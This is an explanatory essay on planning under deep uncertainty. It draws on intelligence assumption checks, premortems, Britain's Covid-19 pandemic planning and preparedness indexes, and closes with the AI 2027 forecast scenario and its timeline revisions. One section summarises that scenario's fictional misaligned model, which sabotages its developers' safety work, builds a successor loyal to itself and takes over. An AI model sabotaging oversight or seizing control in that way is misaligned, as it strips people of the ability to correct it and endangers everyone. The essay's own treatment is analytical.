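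Analysts could have done this in 2002 for the judgment that Iraq had chemical weapons. One supporting assumption was that Iraq had obstructed inspectors because it had weapons to hide. Iraq had hidden weapons in the early 1990s, which supported the assumption, but a weak government might also want its neighbours to think it was armed. Analysts also had a large gap in their information because inspectors had left the country in 1998. The assumption could easily have been true in 1991 and out of date by 2002. If it was wrong, other evidence, such as purchases of equipment that also had civilian uses, became much less convincing.

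This should have made the analysts less certain and made it clearer to their readers how much of the case rested on Iraq's past behaviour, though it would not have shown that Iraq had no chemical weapons.

The check covers roughly the first two steps of assumption-based planning, which are finding the assumptions and asking what could break them. Analysts can add indicators, which work much like Dewar's signposts, but they leave the shaping and hedging to policymakers. So evidence about the check can't show whether the full method works. The check also wouldn't have solved the main problem with the Iraq war plan, because people had already pointed out the plan's weak assumptions.

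### RAND's review of 63 papers

Artner and colleagues examined three small samples of intelligence papers to see how analysts used structured techniques and what the techniques added.

| Sample | Papers | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 |
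| Total | 63 | 18 |

Most of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and only one was based on an assumptions check. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all of these included a note on how the analysts did their research.

The papers without a structured technique were often well informed, but they tended to predict a single outcome in which current trends continued. The papers that used one generally considered a wider range of outcomes. They also tended to have clearer arguments and to separate assumptions from conclusions better, and the paper with the assumptions check did this especially well.

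The finding about a wider range of outcomes is partly true by definition, since an analyst who writes three scenarios has considered three outcomes. The reviewers could also see which papers used a technique, and they rated quality by their own judgment. Analysts may have chosen the techniques for broad questions about the future, where any careful writer would discuss several possibilities. The review suggests that the techniques encourage useful habits, but it can't separate their effect from the effects of the topic or the analyst.

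Artner and colleagues did not examine whether the papers were accurate. They present the review as a pilot for larger studies.

The reviewers also found that many of the National Intelligence Council's papers listed key assumptions at the beginning but offered no alternatives in case those assumptions were wrong. Davis had criticised defence analysts for the same habit. One memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought open to challenge, and they wanted the analysts to weigh the evidence for it and discuss what would happen if it failed. Several papers with scenarios lacked concrete indicators of which scenario was becoming more likely.

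### Experiments on related techniques

The controlled experiments that Artner and colleagues summarise gave mixed results, and none of them tested the key assumptions check itself:

- In 2000 the Joint Military Intelligence College published two experiments on structured hypothesis testing with analysts at military intelligence centres. The method markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other.
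- In 2004 MITRE tested a technique in which people compare several hypotheses and look for evidence against each. It reduced their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants who had no professional intelligence background.
- In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate.
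- Academic studies found that appointing a devil's advocate did not necessarily make a group reconsider its assumptions, and sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

Supporters of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to make predictions. This is a fair answer to Tetlock's result, and Dewar would have said the same about his own imagined worlds. But planners still have to decide which assumptions to spend money on. If vivid stories make unlikely failures seem probable, planners may pay for the wrong hedges.

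In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock published a broader critique of structured techniques. They argued that the designers usually try to correct an error in one direction without checking whether they have caused the opposite error. For example, a technique meant to reduce overconfidence could leave analysts underconfident.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows why this matters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose analysts say "90 per cent" about events that happen 70 per cent of the time. Their average score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25. If a technique lowers their confidence so much that they say "50 per cent" instead, their score is still 0.25, so they have become less confident without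 becoming more accurate.

Chang and colleagues also questioned whether breaking a problem into parts makes analysts' judgments more consistent, as the techniques' designers assume. Nobody had properly tested this, and they suspected that it often makes judgments less consistent. In an assumptions check, analysts must decide how to word each assumption, how confident they are in it and how much depends on it. Two competent teams could disagree at every stage and reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

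This critique shows only that the techniques could do harm. Accuracy also matters less for some purposes than for others. A city doesn't need to know whether the chance of a power cut is 10 or 20 per cent if a generator is worth buying either way.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues that bringing structured techniques and forecasting methods closer together would improve analysts' judgments about the future. A combination would also be easier to evaluate, because researchers can score a numerical forecast once they know the outcome.

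### Imagining that the plan has failed

Psychologists have run more direct experiments on the premortem, an exercise in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. It resembles the hedging step of assumption-based planning, but it starts from the failure of the whole plan rather than of one assumption.

Collins's *The premortem* summarises a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five approaches. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

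Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, ran two smaller experiments about a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. The plan gave people five days to change their email passwords. In the first experiment, each of 53 students imagined that the plan had failed, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence in the plan fell most among those who imagined failure, and the difference was large by the usual standards of psychology (d = 0.81). In the second, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in groups. The researchers had expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

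These experiments mostly measured confidence, so Chang and colleagues' objection applies to them. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and it is hard to determine how confident they should have been about a hypothetical lockdown. Klein developed the premortem, so he was helping to test his own technique.

Field exercises with 52 Army cadets came closer to measuring outcomes. The cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a premortem for half of them and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. These results are encouraging, but the cadets could simply change their plan, while commanders planning an invasion face years of consequences and superiors who may not want to hear about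 problems.

### Is it enough that planners find a method useful?

In their 1993 report on assumption-based planning, Dewar and his colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could "prove" that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years would not help without a rival plan for comparison. They proposed instead to judge the method by whether planners found it useful. By that standard they called it a success, because Army planners working on doctrine and personnel had used it and others were considering it.

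A method that planners find useless probably won't help them, so this test can rule out bad methods. Passing it is much weaker evidence that a method prevents surprises. A workshop can feel productive and end with a clear list of actions even if none of them turns out to matter. Organisations also adopt methods for other reasons. After the failure over Iraq's weapons, the intelligence agencies needed to show that they had changed, and they adopted many techniques because these seemed likely to work.

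Using assumption-based planning in one part of an organisation may not protect the rest, either. The Army had been using it for a decade before the invasion of Iraq. But Central Command and senior civilian officials controlled the war plan, and they did not prepare a fallback in case its main assumptions were wrong.

The intelligence agencies' techniques don't clearly pass the usefulness test. In nearly all their unclassified interviews, Artner and colleagues heard that many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming, especially for urgent work. Supporters said that using them early could save time on editing and coordination later. None of the agencies in the study routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis.

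Gustafson makes a better case for the techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, arguing that their main value is in making reasoning clearer and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. They also leave a record that colleagues can review as events develop. RAND's pilot gives this some support, since the papers that used structured techniques tended to have clearer reasoning and considered more outcomes. Gustafson also says that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, but none of the studies described here tested that or measured whether organisations that check their assumptions suffer fewer damaging surprises.

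Researchers could test these techniques more than they have. Artner and colleagues suggest comparing groups of working analysts who use a technique with groups who don't, and reviewing old papers on questions whose answers later became known, such as the properties of a secret weapon. An organisation that writes dozens of similar plans each year could assign an assumptions check to half of them at random. After a few years, it could count the damaging surprises in each half and how often planners had a hedge in place before they needed it.

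## Pandemic plans and Covid-19

Within a few months in early 2020, nearly every government faced the same new disease. Britain responded with a detailed plan made for a different disease. Researchers had recently scored 195 countries on their general ability to deal with outbreaks. Covid-19 therefore allows more comparison than the Pentagon's wars or the Army's workshop did, though the countries differed in much more than their planning.

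### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Under the strategy, planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die. In a population of 67 million, that comes to about 837,500 deaths. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 of these deaths in the first 15 weeks.

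Officials kept a separate scenario for a new disease other than influenza. Their risk assessments gave these numbers of deaths:

| Year | Influenza pandemic | Other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000. That is more than a thousand times the 2019 figure for a new disease, but only about a quarter of the figure for influenza. Planners had imagined that influenza could cause a disaster on this scale, but not that anything else could.

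The small figure came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which killed 774 people worldwide. The government's expert committee had called an outbreak of that kind likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Officials then planned for nothing larger, treating deep uncertainty about a bigger outbreak as a low probability.

Each scenario also had its own countermeasures. The programme for rare, dangerous infections included contact tracing and isolation, and its four new treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. The influenza strategy included neither measure on a large scale. Officials believed that this strategy would adapt to other diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

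### The assumption that nobody could stop the virus

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that the strategy's choice of the wrong disease was a smaller error than its assumption that a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain and that local measures to slow it could not be relied on to "buy time".

That premise explains most of what the strategy left out. The strategy did not mention suppression, meaning measures strong enough to make an epidemic shrink. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and would rely on voluntary compliance, with legal coercion as a last resort. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people had to stay at home.

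Hancock had a reason to blame the document, which he had inherited when he took the job about 18 months before the pandemic. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed. Whitty believed officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but he also considered it sensible to have a plan in case all else failed.

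In Dewar's terms the premise was load-bearing, and there was evidence that it was vulnerable. Several countries had stopped SARS in 2003, and South Korea had ended an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015 after quarantining about 17,000 people. Influenza spreads more easily than either disease, which is a reason to doubt that containment would work, but that doubt did not justify leaving containment out of the plan.

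The government effectively abandoned the strategy when the pandemic struck, so nobody knows how it would have performed. A crude calculation suggests why ministers gave it up. Hallett reports that Covid-19 killed between 0.67 and 1.18 per cent of the people it infected. If 80 per cent of the population had caught it before a vaccine arrived, between about 360,000 and 630,000 people would have died, not counting any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.

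Ministers had to improvise instead. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what one would achieve. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling that estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, though a better plan might not have removed the whole delay.

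### What the exercises had shown

The government had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years earlier. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day MERS exercise that the chief medical officer had commissioned partly to identify gaps in planning. The scenario grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine, and the exercise produced a list of 12 actions to take, including writing a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

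The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them but completed neither of those two papers. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to help people in quarantine, first heard of the exercise in 2022.

Eight months after Alice, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of the influenza plans. They concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". But Cygnus began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, when the virus had already spread across the country, so participants had no chance to try to stop it and the exercise could not expose the strategy's main assumption.

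Ministers came close to questioning that assumption. In February 2017 they agreed to consider telling non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and using "more radical measures" to control transmission. The board they set up to act on Cygnus left all three out of its work plan. It then did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a no-deal Brexit. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus had still not been fully acted on.

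Hallett recommends that the government assess a wider range of scenarios, hold a national exercise at least every three years, and publish a plan of action within six months of each one. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, had told the inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. The unfinished lessons partly support her objection. Planning for six scenarios will not make a department safer if it can't finish its work on one, unless the additional scenarios lead it to buy things that are useful in several of them.

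Some officials have since reached a similar conclusion. Chris Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, said the department had been "overreliant on plans, period", and that it now thought more about flexible capabilities. Whitty wanted "building blocks", the same term Davis used for military forces.

### Scoring countries' capabilities

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had published a measure of such capabilities two months before the first reports of Covid-19. In the centre's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), they warned that no country was fully ready.

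For the first Global Health Security Index, researchers answered 140 questions about each country from public information and grouped the answers into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and exposure to risk. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports an average score of slightly over 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom came second.

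The GHS Index profile *United States* gives the country 100 for laboratory systems and 100 for emergency response planning, but 0 for exercising its response plans. The zero lowered the country's total by only about 2.3 points. Exercises made up 13.7 per cent of the response category, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, and the American scores imply that the six categories counted about equally (0.137 × 100 ÷ 6). Adding up scores assumes that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Davis, by contrast, had broken the task of stopping an army into parts because the failure of any one could ruin the mission.

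The perfect laboratory score soon looked wrong. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out test kits with a faulty component, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. Despite its excellent laboratories, the country could do very little testing while the virus was taking hold. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* explains that the index's public national data did not cover testing by the states or how well anyone carried out the plans. A ranking of governments' readiness for AI emergencies would have the same weakness if it relied on published policies.

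### Did higher scores mean fewer deaths?

Early studies suggested that the index was useless or even misleading. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with deaths per million people up to July 2020. It found a weak correlation (0.31) in the wrong direction, with higher-scoring countries tending to report more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* noted that the index had failed most published tests.

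The result depends partly on the date when the count of deaths ends. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was none, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. One likely reason is that the first wave hit western Europe hardest, while much of eastern Europe, where scores were lower, was not hit hard until the following winter. Vaccination had also begun by July 2021.

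Differences in record-keeping can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose Covid-19 kills 1,000 people per million in each of two countries. The better-prepared country has good laboratories and records 900 of those deaths, while the other records 300. The better-prepared country then appears to have three times the death rate. It is also likely to be richer and to have more old people, who were far more likely to die of the disease.

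*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both problems. The table shows how death rates 300 days after a country's first case changed with each 10 per cent increase in the index score, with national income held constant. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

| Measure of deaths | Ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
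| Adjusted for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Adjusted for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both adjustments, a higher score was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths, though the range for the ratio extends to 1.00, which would mean no difference. The association was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84.

This is better evidence than the raw correlations, because the errors it corrects are large and would make prepared countries look bad. It still doesn't show that preparedness saved lives. Where few deaths are registered, the totals are estimates from models. Countries also differed in how much their people travelled and trusted their governments, and in how easily they could close their borders. Researchers can reach different answers without making a mistake, because they can choose different end dates and ways of counting deaths.

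It is hard even to say which countries did worst. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* compares official figures with estimates of excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the normal number). Judged by excess deaths, the United States and Brazil did badly, but Russia, Mexico and many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America did worse.

The average is also weak evidence about any one country. The index may well have measured something useful across 195 countries and still have been badly wrong about the two it ranked highest.

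### Vaccines for a disease nobody had planned for

The most successful preparation for Covid-19 was research on other diseases. Britain was vaccinating the public by December 2020, though in May there was still no vaccine for SARS or MERS, and *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* said it was "difficult to feel optimistic" about finding one for Covid-19 soon.

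The speed came largely from vaccine platforms, which are standard ways of delivering genetic instructions for part of a virus into human cells. The cells make that part, usually a protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a new virus, developers change the instructions and keep most of the rest, including much of the manufacturing process. The day counts in the table start from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus.

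| Vaccine | Earlier work on the platform | First person dosed in a trial | First authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Influenza, Zika and other viruses | 16 March (65 days) | 18 December, US (342 days) |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Cancer and influenza | 23 April (103 days) | 2 December, UK (326 days) |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | MERS and other diseases | 23 April (103 days) | 30 December, UK (354 days) |

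The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

These platforms were response capabilities in Davis's sense, since they were useful against many threats and nobody had to predict which would come. But the developers also had knowledge specific to coronaviruses, because researchers working on MERS had already learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. The same kinds of platform have not yet produced a vaccine against HIV, whose proteins vary far more.

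Not every attempt to adapt a vaccine platform to Covid-19 succeeded. Merck used the platform behind its successful Ebola vaccine but gave up in January 2021 because the immune response was too weak. CureVac used mRNA, as Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech did, but its first vaccine was only about 48 per cent effective. A government that backed a single developer could easily have chosen one of these. Britain's expensive but successful hedge was to order six vaccines of four different types by August 2020, before any of them had finished its trials.

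The vaccines were developed at record speed but still came too late for the first wave. More than 60,000 people in the UK had died by the time public vaccination began on 8 December 2020. Until then the country depended on testing, isolation and protective equipment, and it often had a capability but could not use it at the necessary scale. Wormald said that Britain never ran out of protective equipment nationally, but some hospitals and care homes did, because it was hard to get supplies out of the stockpile quickly. Public Health England could develop a test for a new virus, but it had never planned to test the whole population. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, Britain abandoned community testing in spring 2020, just as the virus was starting to spread rapidly.

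South Korea had built the missing parts after its MERS outbreak, including a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Hunt told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from countries like South Korea. He may be right, but South Korea also had recent experience of a similar disease and a government and public willing to accept quarantine.

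Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had displaced much of the pandemic work, but they also helped somewhat with the response to Covid-19. Ministers told the inquiry that the preparations left the government with about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. Officials had also increased their stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. The ministers were defending their own decisions, and the extra staff, medicines and knowledge did not replace the unfinished work on hospitals and social care.

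A government can have a capability and the means to deliver it, but people may still not use it. By mid-2021, Hong Kong had plenty of vaccine and very few infections. Many older residents saw little reason to risk side effects, and officials did not press them hard to get vaccinated. When the Omicron variant arrived in early 2022, most people over 80 had not had two doses, and for several weeks the city had one of the highest death rates recorded in the pandemic.

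## Planning AI policy around a forecast: the AI 2027 scenario

Britain's influenza strategy rested on a point scenario. Probably the best-known point scenario for AI is *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In this story, AI overtakes humans at every mental task over roughly the course of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described their goal as "predictive accuracy" and said they were not recommending any course of action. But people are tempted to plan around such a specific forecast, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed their dates several times.

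### What the scenario depicts

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI models to speed up its own research. The speeds in the table refer to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more ability from the same computing power.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make OpenBrain's progress 50 per cent faster |
| January 2027 | A model called Agent-2 triples the pace |
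| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 writes software better than any human, and the pace reaches 4 times normal |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and the pace reaches 50 times normal |
| October 2027 | An insider leaks a warning about Agent-4, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it |

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

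The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it. People give AI more and more control, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the second, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and ends up with systems that do what people want.

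### How the authors chose 2027

The authors wrote the first few months of the scenario, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

When work on the scenario began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts was 2027, meaning he gave it an even chance of arriving by then. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. They still considered 2027 the single most likely year, or close to it.

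The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 5 per cent in 2030, and spreads the other 50 per cent thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

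This distinction soon got lost. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Nine months later, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said newspapers had wrongly described the group as confident about that year. The complaint was fair, but putting a year in a forecast's title will probably lead some readers to plan for that year.

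### The case for writing a detailed story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for governing AI sound good only because nobody has spelled out how they would work. It recommends that people who propose a policy write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, the writer should ask what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every company and government has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The equilibrium question exposes plans that assume, for example, that two rival countries will sign a treaty and neither will look for a way around it.

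One of the group's examples is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. The test goes roughly like this:

1. Put the policy into a future. Congress passes a strict liability law in 2026, and everything else goes as in AI 2027.
2. Ask what happens next. The law may stop OpenBrain from releasing some risky products. By the autumn of 2027, however, the danger comes from Agent-4, which the company uses only internally.
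3. Check what each side wants. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it could lose control of it. If it shuts Agent-4 down, it gives up its lead to China. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice, because after a loss of control there may be no court left to hear the case.
4. Change the policy, or defend a different future.

Liability laws may still be useful. A supporter might worry more about criminals misusing a released model, in which case the developer would still exist to be sued. Another might see the law as one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both answers, but suggests that supporters of a modest policy write a future in which it matters, then ask how much they had to distort the story to make it matter. This is more useful than arguing about whether liability is a good idea in general.

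The test also changed the group's own plans. For a later scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either could fully automate coding. This plan rested on what Dewar would call an unstated load-bearing assumption, that the two countries would have the technology to check on each other. The group realised that much of this technology did not exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

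According to Lifland, the authors tried to write a hopeful ending to AI 2027 in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but they could not make the international politics believable. They may have failed partly because their imagination was limited. But they learned from the attempt that the hopeful ending they published depended on luck, because the few months it allowed might easily have been too short.

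### The case against

As with the Army's trend projections, each added detail makes a story less likely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story, and the rest of the plot makes the full scenario even less likely.

Detail tends to make a scenario seem more likely to readers. People judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project warns that writers can make the same mistake, because they have worked out one future in detail but not the others.

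A writer who always picks the most likely next event will also produce a story that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The writer leaves it out every month because it probably won't happen that month, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63 per cent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more such events.

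The main danger for a government is making a policy that fits the scenario too closely. Officials who accepted AI 2027 might spend most of their money on preventing China from stealing American models, because in the scenario the theft of Agent-2 intensifies the race. This would help little if Chinese companies caught up through their own research, or if terrorists used a model that anyone could download. Britain's influenza strategy was also fitted too closely to one scenario.

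The AI Futures Project agrees that relying too much on one scenario may be the biggest risk of its approach. But it says policies should also work in many other plausible worlds, which is partly why it writes several scenarios with different starting points and branches. It compares a good story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which the client should require but not treat as sufficient. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it still leaves a government with no way to choose between two policies that both pass.

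### How the early predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development set 12 months into the scenario would take about 18 months. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent.

| Prediction | Outcome |
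|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| China starts to merge its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
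| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| The leading company can keep out top cybercriminals by mid-2026 | The authors judged that OpenAI and Anthropic could not |

The authors' predictions scored higher on technology and business than on politics and security. The authors did the grading themselves, and the overall score depends on the method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent.

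The scenario's accurate predictions for 2025 are also only weak evidence that the more dramatic events it describes for 2027 will happen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

The rest of the scenario depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and in early 2026 the prediction for this speed-up looked like one of the weakest. A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts raised this as an objection to the 65 per cent figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the speed-up was growing at about the rate they had expected, but from a lower starting point than they had believed in 2025. Within months, new evidence suggested that the speed-up was ahead of the scenario's prediction.

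### Later, then sharply earlier

For most of the year after publication, the authors' dates moved later. These are their medians for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

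The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that these estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

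All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In January, Lifland had not expected that chance to reach 50 per cent until 2035.

The revision relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues checked the result with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these methods use the same estimate or Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group also couldn't say with much confidence why its model had been wrong.

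But the new evidence is about the speed of research inside a leading AI company, which matters more to this forecast than most test scores. One method assumes that the recent pace continues without accelerating further, and it still puts the automated researcher before the end of 2027. A government would be unwise to dismiss the forecast just because its authors have changed their minds before.

A government would be just as unwise to change its plans every time the forecast is revised. If it had followed Kokotajlo's median, it would have prepared for 2028, relaxed in January 2026 because it seemed to have until the end of 2030, and learned ten months later that it might have about a year. If it had cancelled a slow project in January, it could not recover the lost time.

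### A panel that expects a longer wait

Other forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

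Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Combining the two medians gives a rough 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) that AGI arrives by 2050.

The panel was also forecasting a different milestone, AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could automate its AI research years before anyone sold such a system. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also explicitly assumed that development will go as fast as possible, which the panel did not assume.

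These differences probably explain only part of the gap. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would nearly meet the panel's standard of skill, and Lifland and colleagues think one could well exist before 2028. The panel answered six months before METR's estimate, and at least one of its short-term forecasts soon looked too low. The median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

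The panel's later dates therefore deserve less weight than they did in the spring, but they still matter. Informed people's estimates still differ by decades, which makes this a case of deep uncertainty.

### Using a few contrasting futures

Alternatively, planners can test each policy against a small set of futures. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, describes a grid that combines three AGI scenarios (arrival in about 5 years, arrival in about 20 years, or no sudden change) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. This gives nine futures, few enough for a team to discuss each policy in every one.

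A grid can show combinations that a single list would hide. Most people worried about AI would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5. But if making AI safe turns out to be easy, an earlier date might be better because people would enjoy the benefits sooner. A policy of delay could therefore be valuable under some combinations and wasteful under others.

To reduce the risk of leaving out something important, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had an independent group of experts comment on its advanced-AI scenarios as it developed them.

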